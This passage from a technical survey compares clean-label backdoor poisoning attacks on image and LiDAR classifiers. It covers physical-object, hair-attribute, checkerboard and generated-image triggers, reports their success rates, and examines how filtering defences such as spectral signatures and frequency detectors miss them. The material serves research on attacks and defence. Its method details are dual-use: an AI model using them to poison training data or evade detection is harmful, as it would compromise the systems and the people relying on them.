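| Tennis ball | Everything | 73.0% | 26.9% | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| Phone | Last layer | 77.9% | 84.7% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Phone | Everything | 56.4% | 2.2% | 61.5% | 32.2% |

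Gradient matching is the most reliable of the three methods. The other two work well on faces, or when most of the network is frozen, but they become much weaker on animals when the victim fine-tunes the whole network, which changes the features.

A comparison attack that added the object to target-class images and kept their labels succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. For faces, the poisoned images were real photographs of the target person wearing the accessory. Turner and colleagues had found that the same approach failed with the corner stamp. The comparison is also close to a clean-model control, because its tests used the same trigger photographs and pairs of classes as the main attack's. Sunglasses evidently do not make a network classify the wearer as the target person unless poisoning has trained it to, so nearly all of the main attack's success comes from the backdoor. The label-consistent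 attack, with a digital picture of the object as its stamp, reached 12.6% in one case and stayed below 2% in the others.

Dao and colleagues used half of the trigger photographs to compute the poisons, then measured the attack's success on all of them. This overlap hardly matters for sunglasses, because with gradient matching and full fine-tuning, the success rate on unused photographs must be at least 98.2% even if the attack worked on every photograph it had used. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 50.6% for the tennis ball and 23% for the phone. The true rates are probably higher, but a test on new photographs would show whether they are.

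Dao and colleagues write that their attack beats mislabelled photographs throughout the animal tests. This is true of gradient matching, but when the victim fine-tunes the whole network, its lead is only two to five points, with a standard deviation of nearly five points between runs. They explain the advantage by saying that the network merely memorises mislabelled photographs, while their noise carries features of the object that generalise. Much of the advantage may simply come from using more photographs. If the three objects appear equally often in the cat pictures, the attacker computed the noise from more than 200 photographs of each, while the dirty-label attack had only about 30 photographs to show the network.

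The noise seems to contain the trigger object. When Dao and colleagues amplified the noise, they could make out the shapes of sunglasses and beards on the altered faces, and several tennis balls on a koala. In that sense, the trigger is in the training data but is too faint to see easily.

They also compared their methods with the two older attacks that hide the trigger. When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, gradient matching succeeded 74.2% of the time with the tennis ball and 65.5% with the phone, compared with 62.9% and 51.1% for Sleeper Agent. The comparison slightly favours gradient matching, because it used the soft penalty while Sleeper Agent was held to the strict limit. Hidden Trigger's success rates were 1.1% and 0.1%, as weak as in earlier tests on fully trained networks.

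In separate tests with the tennis ball, the number of poisoned images mattered more than the strength of the perturbation. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the success rate was 16.5% when 2.5% of the koala class was altered, 64.6% at 10% and 93.2% at 30%. With 10% altered, cutting the budget to 4/255 lowered the rate only to 55.2%. Sleeper Agent was much more sensitive to its budget on CIFAR-10.

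The attack hardly transfers between architectures. With 20% of the class altered, poisons computed on a ResNet-18 worked 81.5% of the time on another ResNet-18, 0.4% on MobileNetV2 and not at all on VGG11. Poisons computed on an ensemble of four architectures worked 87% to 94% of the time on the three convolutional networks and 37.2% on a small transformer, but the ensemble included every victim's architecture, so the tests do not show how well the poisons would work on an architecture outside it. An attacker who guesses the wrong architecture may therefore achieve nothing, whereas Sleeper Agent's poisons kept about a third of their effect in a similar situation.

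### When the object turns up by chance

Sunglasses, like reflections, appear in photographs by accident, and the owner of a face-recognition system may well test it on people wearing them. The attack is somewhat harder to discover because it should redirect only one person, and because clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in all of Dao and colleagues' tests.

But their success rates cover only that person, or only cats, and do not measure how often the model would misidentify a colleague in the same sunglasses or a cat beside a lemon. A backdoor that works on tennis balls of any size and in any light has to tolerate a lot of variation, which makes it more likely to respond to things that merely resemble tennis balls. An attacker could choose a rarer object to avoid accidental activations, but it would look more suspicious, which removes some of the advantage of using a real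 object.

The same tension runs through an attempt to find trigger objects automatically. Photographing accessories is slow work, and an early study of them needed more than 3,000 pictures of faces. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched existing collections instead, looking for objects that already appear next to many others. The search has three steps:

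1. Draw a network in which every class of object is a point. Join two classes if they appear in the same photograph, and record how many photographs they share.
2. Rank the classes by how central they are. In the simplest version, this means counting how many other classes each one appears with. Other versions weight the links by the number of shared photographs, or measure centrality in more elaborate ways.
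3. Take all the classes linked to a promising trigger, ignore rare links between them, and look for the largest group in which no two are still linked. An exact answer would take too long to compute, so an approximate one has to do.

Suppose pencils often appear with desks, notebooks and glasses. If desks and notebooks also often appear together, the last step keeps only one of them. Otherwise a network trained to respond to pencils might also learn to respond to notebooks, because they would often be in the same pictures. In Open Images, a large public collection of photographs with all their objects labelled, jeans emerged as a possible trigger for a group that included skateboards, guitars and motorcycles.

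Wenger and colleagues then trained networks on the datasets they had found in that collection and in ImageNet. They report that the resulting backdoors behaved like those trained on photographs staged for the purpose. This was not a clean-label attack, because they changed the labels, for example relabelling every photograph of a table with a pencil on it as "chair". The study shows that potential triggers are common in ordinary data, but not that such objects become triggers while the labels stay correct. Dao and colleagues' failed comparison suggests that a few dozen correctly labelled examples would not be enough, though an object might become a trigger if it appeared in most pictures of one class and in few other pictures.

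The search also favours objects that would trigger the backdoor by accident. A central object gives the attacker plenty of photographs, but a backdoor that responded to jeans would activate throughout the day. The best trigger for a secret backdoor would be an object that appears in enough photographs for training but seldom in front of the victim's camera.

Researchers also call a trigger "natural" when no attacker put it in the model. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for patterns that act like backdoor triggers in models that nobody had poisoned, and found 315 in 56 models downloaded from the internet. These triggers need not be objects. They are another reason to run the clean-model control.

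### Changing someone's hair

A trigger can also be an attribute of the person in the picture. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a hairstyle as an example. In its attack, BAAT, the attacker uses a pretrained image editor to add the chosen attribute to some photographs of the target person. The unchanged labels are still correct, since a new hairstyle does not change who someone is. Giving any other face that attribute at test time should then make the model output the target person.

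Zhu and colleagues wanted a trigger that differs from image to image, because many defences work by detecting one repeated pattern. Two existing attacks already used such triggers, but with wrong labels: WaNet bends each image slightly, and ISSBA uses a neural network to hide a faint pattern in it. With correct labels, neither succeeded more than 2.2% of the time on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, even when 80% of the target class's images were altered.

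They trace the failure to two causes. The first is that a trigger that varies between images is harder to learn. When they took the change that ISSBA or WaNet had made to one image and applied it to all the others, the success rate rose, by more than 30 percentage points at low poisoning rates. They also prove a version of this result, but only for randomly drawn images and a much simpler model than a real network. Yu and colleagues' tests at 16/255 are consistent with this, as a single universal pattern worked better than a separate one for each image.

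The other cause is competition from the image's own features, which are hard to weaken. Zhu and colleagues added adversarial noise to every training image at a budget of 16/255, and a VGG-16 network trained on the result still classified 76.72% of clean test images correctly, down from 86.04%. A trigger that varies therefore has to be strong to compete, but strong noise is easy to see. BAAT instead makes a strong change that looks like part of the picture. COMBAT later addressed the same problem with a trained generator.

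A pixel budget doesn't measure how suspicious a change of this kind looks. If the editor turns black hair purple, a pixel might go from (20, 20, 20) to (128, 0, 128). The red and blue values each change by 108, nearly seven times the 16/255 limit. If the hair covers 10,000 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, the change has an l2 norm of about 15,400. Noise that shifts every value in the image by 16 has a norm of about 6,200. The purple hair is a much larger change by both measures, but the edited image may look like an ordinary portrait, while the noisy one looks like a damaged file.

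The budget measures the distance from the original photograph, but an inspector does not have the original and judges whether the picture is believable and fits its label. A small distance is a reasonable guide to both when the trigger is noise, but for an edited attribute, one would have to ask people whether the picture looks edited or run software that detects editing. The pictures would also need to be checked together, since an inspector might accept one portrait with purple hair but become suspicious of forty such portraits of the same person.

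Dao and colleagues object that BAAT requires digital editing at test time, which rules out most uses with a live camera. An attacker might try a wig instead, but it is unknown whether a backdoor trained on digitally edited purple hair would respond to a real wig under office lighting. The failure of pasted sunglasses on real faces gives some reason to doubt it.

### A trigger made of laser points

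Self-driving cars often use LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and records where they bounce back. A detector finds the objects in the resulting 3D point cloud, draws a box around each and classifies it. In *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026), the attacker places an object near cars that a data-collection vehicle will scan. The cars' labels stay correct. Once a detector has trained on the scans, the same object next to a pedestrian or cyclist should make it report a car.

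The method follows Narcissus. Parsons and Li trained a surrogate on one public driving dataset and fine-tuned it on cars from KITTI, the dataset the victim would use. They then took 250 points arranged in a ball two metres across and moved them until the surrogate detected a car there with high confidence. They added these points to cars in 16 of 3,260 training scans (0.5%) and fine-tuned a PointPillars detector on the data.

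An attack counted as a success if the detector no longer detected the person and reported a car within three metres of the trigger. This happened for 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists, an average of 73%. When the trigger was a ball of random points in both training and testing, the average was 42%.

Both the optimised ball and the random one made the detector miss nearly every pedestrian and cyclist, so the optimisation mainly affected whether the detector reported a car instead. Parsons and Li designed the trigger to look like a car to a surrogate trained without poisons, so it may have a similar effect on an unpoisoned victim. The comparison with the random ball does not rule this out, because the detector in that test had also been trained on poisoned scans. Some of the 73% may therefore come from the trigger fooling the detector directly, as with Silent Killer.

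The poisoned detector's accuracy on clean scans was also 6.1 points lower than the original's. Parsons and Li attribute almost all of this to the extra fine-tuning, since the random ball caused a drop of 7.7 points. Fine-tuning on unpoisoned scans would be the proper comparison.

The attack was weaker when transferred to SECOND, a detector that keeps more information about height, even though Parsons and Li altered 10% of the scans, enlarged the trigger and relaxed the definition of success. The optimised trigger succeeded less often than random points, at 47.5% against 56.5%. It did better, at 25.5% against 8.0%, only when they ignored cars that the detector reported with low confidence.

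Parsons and Li also tried a box with the proportions of a car, which should have been easier to mistake for a car than the ball was. With 2% of the scans poisoned, the box succeeded 26% of the time and the ball 61%. They suggest that the ball works better because it looks the same from every viewpoint, while the box often faces the wrong way, and because the ball's points are closer together. Attackers who use everyday objects have less choice of shape.

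The experiment tests the attack on a new sensor only in simulation. Parsons and Li added points to recorded scans, but a solid ball two metres wide would also block the laser from reaching anything behind it. They describe the trigger as inconspicuous, which seems inconsistent with its size. They leave building and scanning a real one to future work.

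## How the attacks compare under equal conditions

In each of the three main head-to-head tests of clean-label attacks, the researchers' own new attack performed best. In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu and colleagues compared Refool with older attacks on traffic signs, faces and photographs. Zeng and colleagues compared Narcissus with older attacks using very few poisoned images, and Yang and colleagues did the same for Checkerboard with a fainter trigger. The label-consistent attack was included in all three tests, with success rates of 78.03%, 3.21% and 0.57%, respectively. Narcissus had a success rate of 97.36% in its own test and 0.53% in the Checkerboard test. Differences in test conditions explain most of this spread, but probably not all of it.

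### The three tests side by side

| | Refool test | Narcissus test | Checkerboard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Victim | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Poisoned images | About 150 | 25 | 20 |
| Share of target class | 20% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Limit on changes to training images | No common limit | 16/255 for most attacks | 10/255 |
| Trigger strength at test time | No common limit | 48/255 for Narcissus, up to 255/255 for older attacks | Same as in training |

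The results below come from these tests and from an appendix in which Yang and colleagues compared the attacks at their published settings, with 500 poisons each. GenBound is the attack Yu and colleagues derived from their generalisation bound. Invisible Poison trains a generator to produce a faint trigger, and Hybrid optimises a combination of triggers. The rates for Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent cover only one source class.

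| Attack | German signs, about 150 poisons | CIFAR-10, 25 poisons | CIFAR-10, 20 poisons | CIFAR-10, 500 poisons, published settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 78.03% | 3.21% | 0.57% | 23.12% |
| Sine wave | 73.26% | – | 0.36% | 92.5% |
| Refool | 91.67% | – | – | – |
| Hidden Trigger | – | 4.87% | – | – |
| Sleeper Agent | – | 6.00% | 0.70% | 61.3% |
| Narcissus | – | 97.36% | 0.53% | 50.1% |
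| Invisible Poison | – | – | 0.60% | 73.1% |
| GenBound | – | – | 10.18% | 93.1% |
| Hybrid | – | – | 7.04% | 90.53% |
| COMBAT | – | – | 6.08% | 92.18% |
| BAAT | – | – | 34.99% | 95.12% |
| Checkerboard | – | – | 95.72% | 100% |

With 500 poisoned images, five of the nine other attacks compared with Checkerboard exceed 90%. Checkerboard's advantage is therefore greatest when an attacker can alter only a few images, and only slightly.

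Refool's lead also depends on the data. On the other datasets Liu and colleagues tested, the label-consistent attack scored between 46.25% and 78.67% and the sine-wave attack between 51.89% and 69.01%. Refool scored higher than both on all of them, but by less than three percentage points on faces. The label-consistent attack beat the sine-wave attack on German signs, Chinese signs and faces, but lost to it on Belgian signs and ImageNet photographs.

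### Why the same attack scores so differently

The label-consistent attack scored lower in the two later tests mostly because they used fewer poisoned images. Turner and colleagues never claimed that it worked with 20 or 25. In their tests, it needed at least 75 with a fully visible stamp and 300 with a faint one. The later results are consistent with this and show only that newer attacks can work with fewer images.

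Narcissus's low success rate is harder to explain. Zeng and colleagues used 25 poisons and a training strength of 16/255, then tripled the trigger's strength at test time. Huynh and colleagues used the same number of poisons and training strength without the tripling, and measured a success rate of 48%. Yang and colleagues used 20 poisons and a strength of 10/255 in both training and testing, and measured 0.53%. COMBAT's success rate fell almost as steeply, from 72% in its designers' test at 16/255 to 6.08%, so both attacks may be very sensitive to strength in this range.

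One of Zeng and colleagues' results does not fit that explanation. With a training budget of only 2/255, Narcissus succeeded about 31% of the time. If they tripled the trigger as usual, its strength was 6/255 at test time, making it fainter than Yang and colleagues' version in both training and testing. The two teams used different target classes (birds for Zeng and colleagues, airplanes for Yang and colleagues), but that seems unlikely to explain a drop from 31% to less than 1%.

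The 500-poison result is also puzzling. Narcissus succeeded only 50.1% of the time, though it should do at least as well with twenty times as many poisons as in the original test. Leaving out the test-time amplification probably doesn't fully explain the low rate, because Huynh and colleagues had already measured 48% without it using only 25 poisons. Yang and colleagues do not give the test-time strength for each attack or say clearly whether they reran all the attacks. The two teams' versions of Narcissus may differ in some detail of the surrogate or the trigger computation, and a third team would have to replicate the attack to settle which result is typical.

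Amplifying the trigger at test time does not explain Narcissus's lead in its own test. Zeng and colleagues let the label-consistent attack, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent use fully visible patches at test time, with changes of up to 255/255, compared with 48/255 for Narcissus. They also gave these attacks data from all the classes, and call the comparison unfair for that reason. The main disadvantage for these attacks was the small number of poisoned images.

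### How the rules favour some attacks

An equal limit on the change to each pixel value favors triggers that cover the whole image. At 10/255, a checkerboard changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 10 and has an l2 norm of about 554, while a 3-by-3 stamp at the same strength has a norm of about 52. The label-consistent attack can use the rest of the allowed change for adversarial perturbation, but its trigger remains much weaker than the checkerboard. It had the same disadvantage in Souri and colleagues' comparison. BAAT, which edits an attribute such as a person's hair, had no pixel limit in the Checkerboard test.

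Yang and colleagues gave every attack that needed a surrogate model one with the same architecture as the victim. This helped the rival attacks, since a real attacker might not know the victim's architecture.

The test also covered three larger or more varied datasets, with 50 poisoned images for CIFAR-100, 20 for CelebA and 520 for the hundred-class ImageNet subset. The perturbation budget was 16/255 for ImageNet and 10/255 for the others.

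| Attack | CIFAR-100 | CelebA, eight classes | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 0.15% | 6.11% | 0.13% |
| Sine wave | 0.35% | 7.17% | 0.11% |
| Narcissus | 11.42% | 8.29% | 10.25% |
| GenBound | 8.04% | 47.82% | 1.37% |
| COMBAT | 4.77% | 36.45% | 57.68% |
| Sleeper Agent | 1.00% | 36.10% | 0.00% |
| BAAT | 83.30% | 37.01% | 93.40% |
| Checkerboard | 96.39% | 100.00% | 83.76% |

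On ImageNet, BAAT beat Checkerboard but changed the training images much more. Among the attacks with a pixel limit, COMBAT came closest to Checkerboard. Its attack success rate was 85.43% when the trigger was 1.5 times as strong at test time, compared with 98.14% for Checkerboard.

Even an unpoisoned model misclassifies about a fifth of the CelebA images, so success rates of 6% to 8% on that dataset may be little more than ordinary errors. The classes are combinations of three attributes (heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile), and Sleeper Agent's source and target classes differ only in whether the person is smiling. Some of its 36.10% success rate may therefore come from the model confusing the two classes. The control does not resolve this, because Yang and colleagues ran it only with the checkerboard trigger.

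Liu and colleagues' test has problems with its baselines. On faces, the label-consistent attack lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 78.50%. If the 60 classes were equally common, misclassifying every image in the target class would lower accuracy by less than two points, so something else probably went wrong when they trained that model. The attack success rate measured on it may be unreliable too.

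*Reflection Backdoor* also reports 24.12% for a *BadNets* attack on German signs, far below the clean-label attacks. This is not good evidence that reflections beat mislabelled patches, because the patched images seem to have had correct labels. The paper lists *BadNets* as an attack that changes labels, but according to a note to the results, the poisoned images came from the target class, so their labels would already be correct. The appendix gives settings for the other two baselines but not for this one. About 3% of the training images carried the patch, twenty times the share that Turner and colleagues needed when they changed the labels on CIFAR-10. A small patch may be harder to learn on larger images, but the low rate fits correct labels better.

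### What each attacker must have

An attack with a lower success rate may be more dangerous if more people could carry it out. Nearly every attacker needs some target-class images to alter and a way to get them into the victim's training set, but the other requirements vary widely.

| Attack | Images from the victim's other classes | Target-class images | Trained network | Outside data | Trigger at test time |
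|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | Yes, or similar images of the same classes | To alter | Surrogate or GAN | Can replace the victim's data | Digital stamp |
| Hidden Trigger | Source class | To alter | The network the victim will reuse | None | Digital patch |
| Sleeper Agent | Yes, all classes | To alter | Surrogate, retrained several times | None | Digital patch |
| Video attack | Yes, all classes | To alter | Clean model of the victim's architecture | None | Digital patch |
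| Silent Killer | At least the source class | To alter | Surrogate | None | Digital pattern or patch |
| GenBound | Half the training set in tests | To alter | Small networks | None | Digital pattern |
| Narcissus | No | To design the trigger and to alter | Surrogate | Images of the same general kind | Digital pattern, or a patch on a phone screen |
| COMBAT | Yes, all classes | To design the trigger and to alter | Surrogate, generator and classifier | None | Digital pattern |
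| DFB | No | To alter | Classifier and generator | Images that include the target class | Digital pattern |
| Sine wave and Checkerboard | No | To alter | None | None | Digital pattern |
| Refool | No | To alter | Networks for choosing reflections | Photographs, and a dataset to test them on | Digital reflection |
| BAAT | No | To alter | Image editor | None | Digital edit |
| Physical objects (Dao and colleagues) | Yes, plus photographs of the source class with the object | To alter | Surrogate of the victim's architecture | None | Real object in front of the camera |

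Researchers who design attacks also publish checklists like this one, and their criteria tend to favour the new attack. Zeng and colleagues ask whether an attack needs only target-class data, and only their own attack, Narcissus, passes. Yang and colleagues ask whether an attack is learning-free, data-free and "closed-form", meaning that a formula gives the trigger directly as the solution of a design problem. Only their Checkerboard attack meets all three criteria, but the last makes no practical difference to an attacker, because the sine wave that Barni and colleagues chose by judgement has an equally simple formula.

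Fixed patterns require the least from the attacker before training. Afterwards, the attacker has to control the exact pixels that reach the classifier, which is possible when uploading a file but hard when standing in front of a camera. Few people could prepare the poisons for Dao and colleagues' attack, but after training anyone can use the trigger by putting on a pair of sunglasses. The three main tests do not cover this trade-off because all their triggers were digital.

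### Why a network learns the trigger

The attacks' designers give different reasons why a network would learn a trigger from correctly labelled images. Turner and colleagues weaken the image's own features so that the network has to use the trigger. Hidden Trigger, Sleeper Agent and the physical attack imitate the effect of mislabelled images. Zeng and colleagues align the trigger with the target class, and Yang and colleagues choose a pattern that stands out statistically from natural images.

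Checkerboard is strong evidence that a trigger does not need to align with the target class. Yang and colleagues used the same pattern to target each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn, with 20 poisons, and the success rate averaged 93.04%. It was 100% for all eight CelebA classes and between 79.25% and 87.63% for ten ImageNet classes. A single pattern is unlikely to represent all of these classes, and the clean-model control showed that an unpoisoned model did not already associate it with airplanes. The results for COMBAT and DFB also suggest that alignment is unnecessary, since their triggers are not designed to resemble the target class either.

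Alignment may still help. Zeng and colleagues made a version of Narcissus to evade a detector by removing the fine detail from the trigger. Poisoning 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 400 images, gave a success rate of 90.30%. A smooth trigger from earlier dirty-label work reached only 12.71% with correct labels and the same number of poisons. Neither trigger had much fine detail, so something else must explain the large difference, and alignment is a good candidate. But without a test on a clean model, some of the aligned trigger's success might come from fooling the model directly.

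The original Narcissus trigger contains a lot of fine detail that natural photographs lack, so it is statistically distinctive as well as aligned. Both properties may contribute to its success with 25 poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues could have separated their effects by also testing the smooth version with 25 poisons.

Distinctiveness best explains which patterns work when there are few poisons and the pattern is faint. In the matched test of eight patterns, random noise almost never worked, while the checkerboard nearly always did. Distinctiveness matters less with more poisons or a stronger pattern, evidently because a network can learn an undistinctive pattern that appears often enough and strongly enough. The success rate of the sine wave, which varies smoothly like a photograph, rose from 0.36% with 20 poisons to 92.5% with 500 at its published settings. When Yu and colleagues doubled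 the strength of fixed random noise, even that worked almost every time.

The case for weakened features is less clear. Checkerboard works without any adversarial perturbation, but the pattern itself might make images harder to classify. When Yang and colleagues tested a defence that looks for unusually low training losses, the poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images, or higher. This is compatible with Turner and colleagues' explanation, but these losses do not show how hard the images would be to classify without the trigger as a clue. A simple test would be to measure a clean model's loss on bird images with and without the checkerboard.

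Weakening the image's features is probably not enough on its own. The label-consistent attack deliberately weakens them and reached 23.12% with 500 poisons, while the sine wave attack reached 92.5% without doing so. In the video attack, perturbing the clips also achieved almost nothing until Zhao and colleagues replaced the ordinary trigger with an optimised one.

Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent keep the trigger out of the training data, so Checkerboard's success isn't evidence for or against imitation. Imitation seems to need more poisoned images, since Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 0.70% with 20 to 61.3% with 500.

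Part of the disagreement arises because the network must both learn to detect the trigger and give it more weight than the rest of the image. Strengthening the trigger only at test time helps to show which of these failed. In the Checkerboard test, multiplying the trigger's strength by 1.5 raised COMBAT's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 6.08% to 23.17%, so the network had probably learned the trigger but not given it enough weight. The rates for the label-consistent attack and the sine wave stayed below 1%, which suggests that the network had hardly learned those triggers. A distinctive pattern should mainly help the network detect the trigger, while alignment with the target class should help the trigger outweigh the other features. This would explain how an unaligned pattern can succeed and why alignment can still be useful.

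### Poisoning generated images

People with few photographs sometimes use an image generator to make variations of them, then train a classifier on both. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (February 2026), Xiang and colleagues tested whether existing attacks still work on such data. They used six small datasets with about 30 to 104 images per class, and made four new images from each photograph with a method based on the image generator Stable Diffusion.

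The attacks poisoned 20% of the target class, first in the original photographs and then among the generated images. The class was five times as large in the second case, so it contained more poisoned images. The success rates below are averages over the six datasets.

| Attack | Original photographs | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 5.96% | 7.21% |
| Label-consistent | 2.43% | 1.81% |
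| Refool | 6.04% | 3.84% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4.21% | 2.42% |
| Narcissus | 25.31% | 18.35% |
| COMBAT | 22.70% | 7.86% |

Four of the six attacks had mostly failed before the generator was used, so their results provide little evidence about generated images. Three of the datasets have only eight or ten classes, so random guessing would give a success rate of 10% or more. Xiang and colleagues also scored Sleeper Agent on all classes, although it targets only one. They gave Narcissus a training budget of 8/255, half the usual, and doubled the trigger at test time instead of tripling it.

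Generated images weaken some attacks, but not in every case. The decline is clearest for COMBAT, whose success rate fell from 40.89% to 14.89% on ten ImageNet classes, from 44.77% to 17.31% on faces, and from 21.36% to 0.88% on cars. Narcissus's success rate fell from 32.44% to 11.15% on pets but rose slightly on faces, from 73.20% to 75.20%.

Xiang and colleagues explain the decline with Yu and colleagues' theorem, which requires that a clean model give triggered target-class images a low probability of belonging to their true class. On the ImageNet classes, this probability averaged 0.33 for the original photographs and 0.45 for generated images, which fits their explanation. On pets it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, which is unlikely to explain why both Narcissus and COMBAT lost most of their effect there.

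Their own attack, InvLBA, puts the trigger into the generator's internal description of the image. Stable Diffusion encodes a photograph as a grid of numbers z, adds noise, and removes the noise in steps before decoding the result into a new picture. Partway through, the attacker changes the description to

z′ = (1 + w)z + b

with the same w and b for every poisoned image. The attacker chooses these values by training them against a surrogate with the victim's architecture, so that it assigns the resulting pictures to the target class. A limit on the difference between z′ and z keeps the change small, and the remaining steps blend it into the picture.

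InvLBA's success rate averaged 71.74% over the six datasets, ranging from 39.91% on cars to 98.27% on the small version of CIFAR-10. With other victim architectures, it ranged from 50% to 98% on three of the datasets. Xiang and colleagues asked 20 people to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. Even after a briefing on what triggers typically look like, the participants chose wrongly about 80% of the time, the error rate expected from guessing.

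The attacker needs the original dataset and must supply the generated images, so InvLBA suits a dishonest data provider better than a single contributor. InvLBA also trains its trigger much like a universal adversarial perturbation, so the trigger might fool models even without poisoning, and there is no report of its success rate on unpoisoned models. This explanation is less likely because a clean model gave the target class an average probability of only 0.38 for the ImageNet classes and 0.23 for pets, on triggered images that really belonged to that class. A trigger that strongly pushed clean models towards the target should have produced much higher values.

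These experiments do not show whether an ordinary pixel trigger can survive an image generator, because for the older attacks Xiang and colleagues added the triggers after generating the images. If an attacker poisoned the original photographs and the victim then made variations of them, the trigger would have to survive encoding, added noise and reconstruction into a natural-looking picture. A one-pixel checkerboard seems especially likely to disappear, while a reflection or a new hair colour might remain because it looks like part of the scene.

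## How well defences detect or remove these backdoors

Defences work on the training data, the model, or the images the model receives, depending on what the defender can access. Someone who trains a classifier can look for poisoned images before training, while someone who buys a finished model may have only its weights and a few clean images. Most defences assume something about how a backdoor behaves, and correctly labelled poisoned images violate several of these assumptions.

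### Filtering the training data

A filter that searches for wrong labels, like the loss-based one that exposed the dirty-label attack, has nothing to find in clean-label data. Other filters compare images within a class, using the network's internal description φ(x) of each image. Activation clustering divides a class's descriptions into two groups and treats a small, clearly separate group as suspicious. The spectral signatures method finds the direction v in which the descriptions vary most. If μ is the class average, each image has the score

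score = ((φ(xᵢ) − μ) · v)²

and the owner removes the images with the highest scores. Suppose ordinary birds typically differ from the average by 1 in any direction, while poisoned birds differ by 6 in one particular direction. If v is that direction, the poisons score 36 and ordinary birds about 1. But 20 poisons among 5,000 birds add only 20/5,000 × 36, or about 0.14, to the variance in that direction. If ordinary birds vary slightly more in some other direction, the method will pick that one and miss the poisons.

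Yang and colleagues tested two more recent filters on Checkerboard, with 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. PoisonSpot, a 2025 defence designed for clean-label attacks, tracks how each training image changes the model's sensitive parameters and compares these changes with those from clean images. It flagged one of the 20 poisoned images (5%) and 73.84% of the clean ones. Flagging images at random at the same rate would have caught about 15 of the 20. Beatrix looks for a class whose features seem to come from two different kinds of image. It gave the target class an anomaly score of 1.30, far below the threshold of about 7.39 for flagging a class.

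Frequency tests don't depend on the network's features. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture, and photographs contain relatively little of the finest texture. In the Narcissus paper's own tests, a detector that looks for unusual fine detail caught every image with the attack's standard trigger, with an overall accuracy of 98.34%, so software can easily detect a pattern that people may overlook.

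Another frequency test, FREAK, checks images as they reach the model. It alters the strength of an image's frequency components and measures how the model's highest score changes. On CIFAR-10 it caught 49% of images with the Checkerboard trigger and wrongly flagged 14% of clean ones. If one incoming image in a thousand carried the trigger, only about one alarm in 280 would be genuine. Yang and colleagues suggest that the pattern is too faint to cause the strong frequency anomaly that FREAK looks for. The better detection rate for Narcissus came from a different detector, so the two results do not show which trigger is easier to find.

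### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

All these filters assume that poisoned images are outliers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this approach cannot work in general. It comes from robust statistics, where most of the data follow a known kind of distribution and an adversary supplies the rest. The guarantees depend on knowing what unpoisoned data look like, for instance that extreme values are rare, and nobody has a comparable mathematical description of photographs.

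In one example, computer-generated hats were pasted onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures, and the labels were kept. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". The poisoned pictures were fairly plausible and correctly labelled, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them.

Khaddaj and colleagues also give an example in which they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary ImageNet model more likely to predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made a model more likely to predict "deer". By most definitions, these objects would count as triggers, although nobody planted them. They conclude that detecting backdoors requires some assumption about the data or the attack.

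The hats are a better example than the tennis ball, because a picture with an added tennis ball does contain a tennis ball. The argument is based only on the images and their labels, so it leaves out other useful information an owner may have, such as knowing that every cat in a hat came from the same contributor.

Existing defences rely on assumptions that can each fail. Feature-based filters assume that poisoned images produce different features in the network from clean ones, and many methods for reconstructing triggers assume that the trigger is small. Some defences assume that training on poisoned images does not help a model classify clean ones, but clean-label poisons are correctly labelled, so they may well help. Certified defences guarantee that an attack with a limited number of poisoned images will fail, but they prevent the model from using features that appear in only a few images.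 This lowers accuracy, because many useful features are rare.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is anything an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a stamp. Let g(k) be the average margin by which the recorded label beats its nearest rival on images with the feature, when the training set contains exactly k other images with it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

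s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The assumption is that if p training images carry the trigger, the trigger is stronger than any other feature shared by p images. The strengths are compared at a fixed fraction of p, usually half.

They reason that a model trained without poisons should do badly on triggered images and a backdoored model should do well, so the strength must be high somewhere between the two. This reasoning fits dirty-label attacks better than clean-label ones, because a model may classify a correctly labelled poison well without having learned the trigger.

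To measure a feature's strength, they trained 100,000 networks per experiment, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10, usually half of it. For every image, they then estimated how much including each training image raised or lowered the margin. A feature's strength is approximately the average effect that images with the feature have on one another, minus the average effect that all other images have on them. If adding a stamped image raises the margin on other stamped images by 0.5, and adding an unstamped one raises it by 0.1, the strength is 0.4.

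The detector looks for the group of images with the greatest strength. An exact search would take too long, so it starts with a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this increases the group's strength. It repeats the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. It then scores each image by how often it appears in the final groups, and normally removes the top 10%.

The table shows accuracy on triggered images for clean-label attacks. Higher is better, and accuracy would be about 87% without an attack. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and inverse self-paced learning separates groups of images when training on one group does not help a model classify the others.

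| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest-feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent, 1.5% | 75.58% | 82.83% | 80.65% | 85.41% | 85.89% | 83.72% |
| Label-consistent, 5% | 41.89% | 51.05% | 51.18% | 85.60% | 86.11% | 84.79% |
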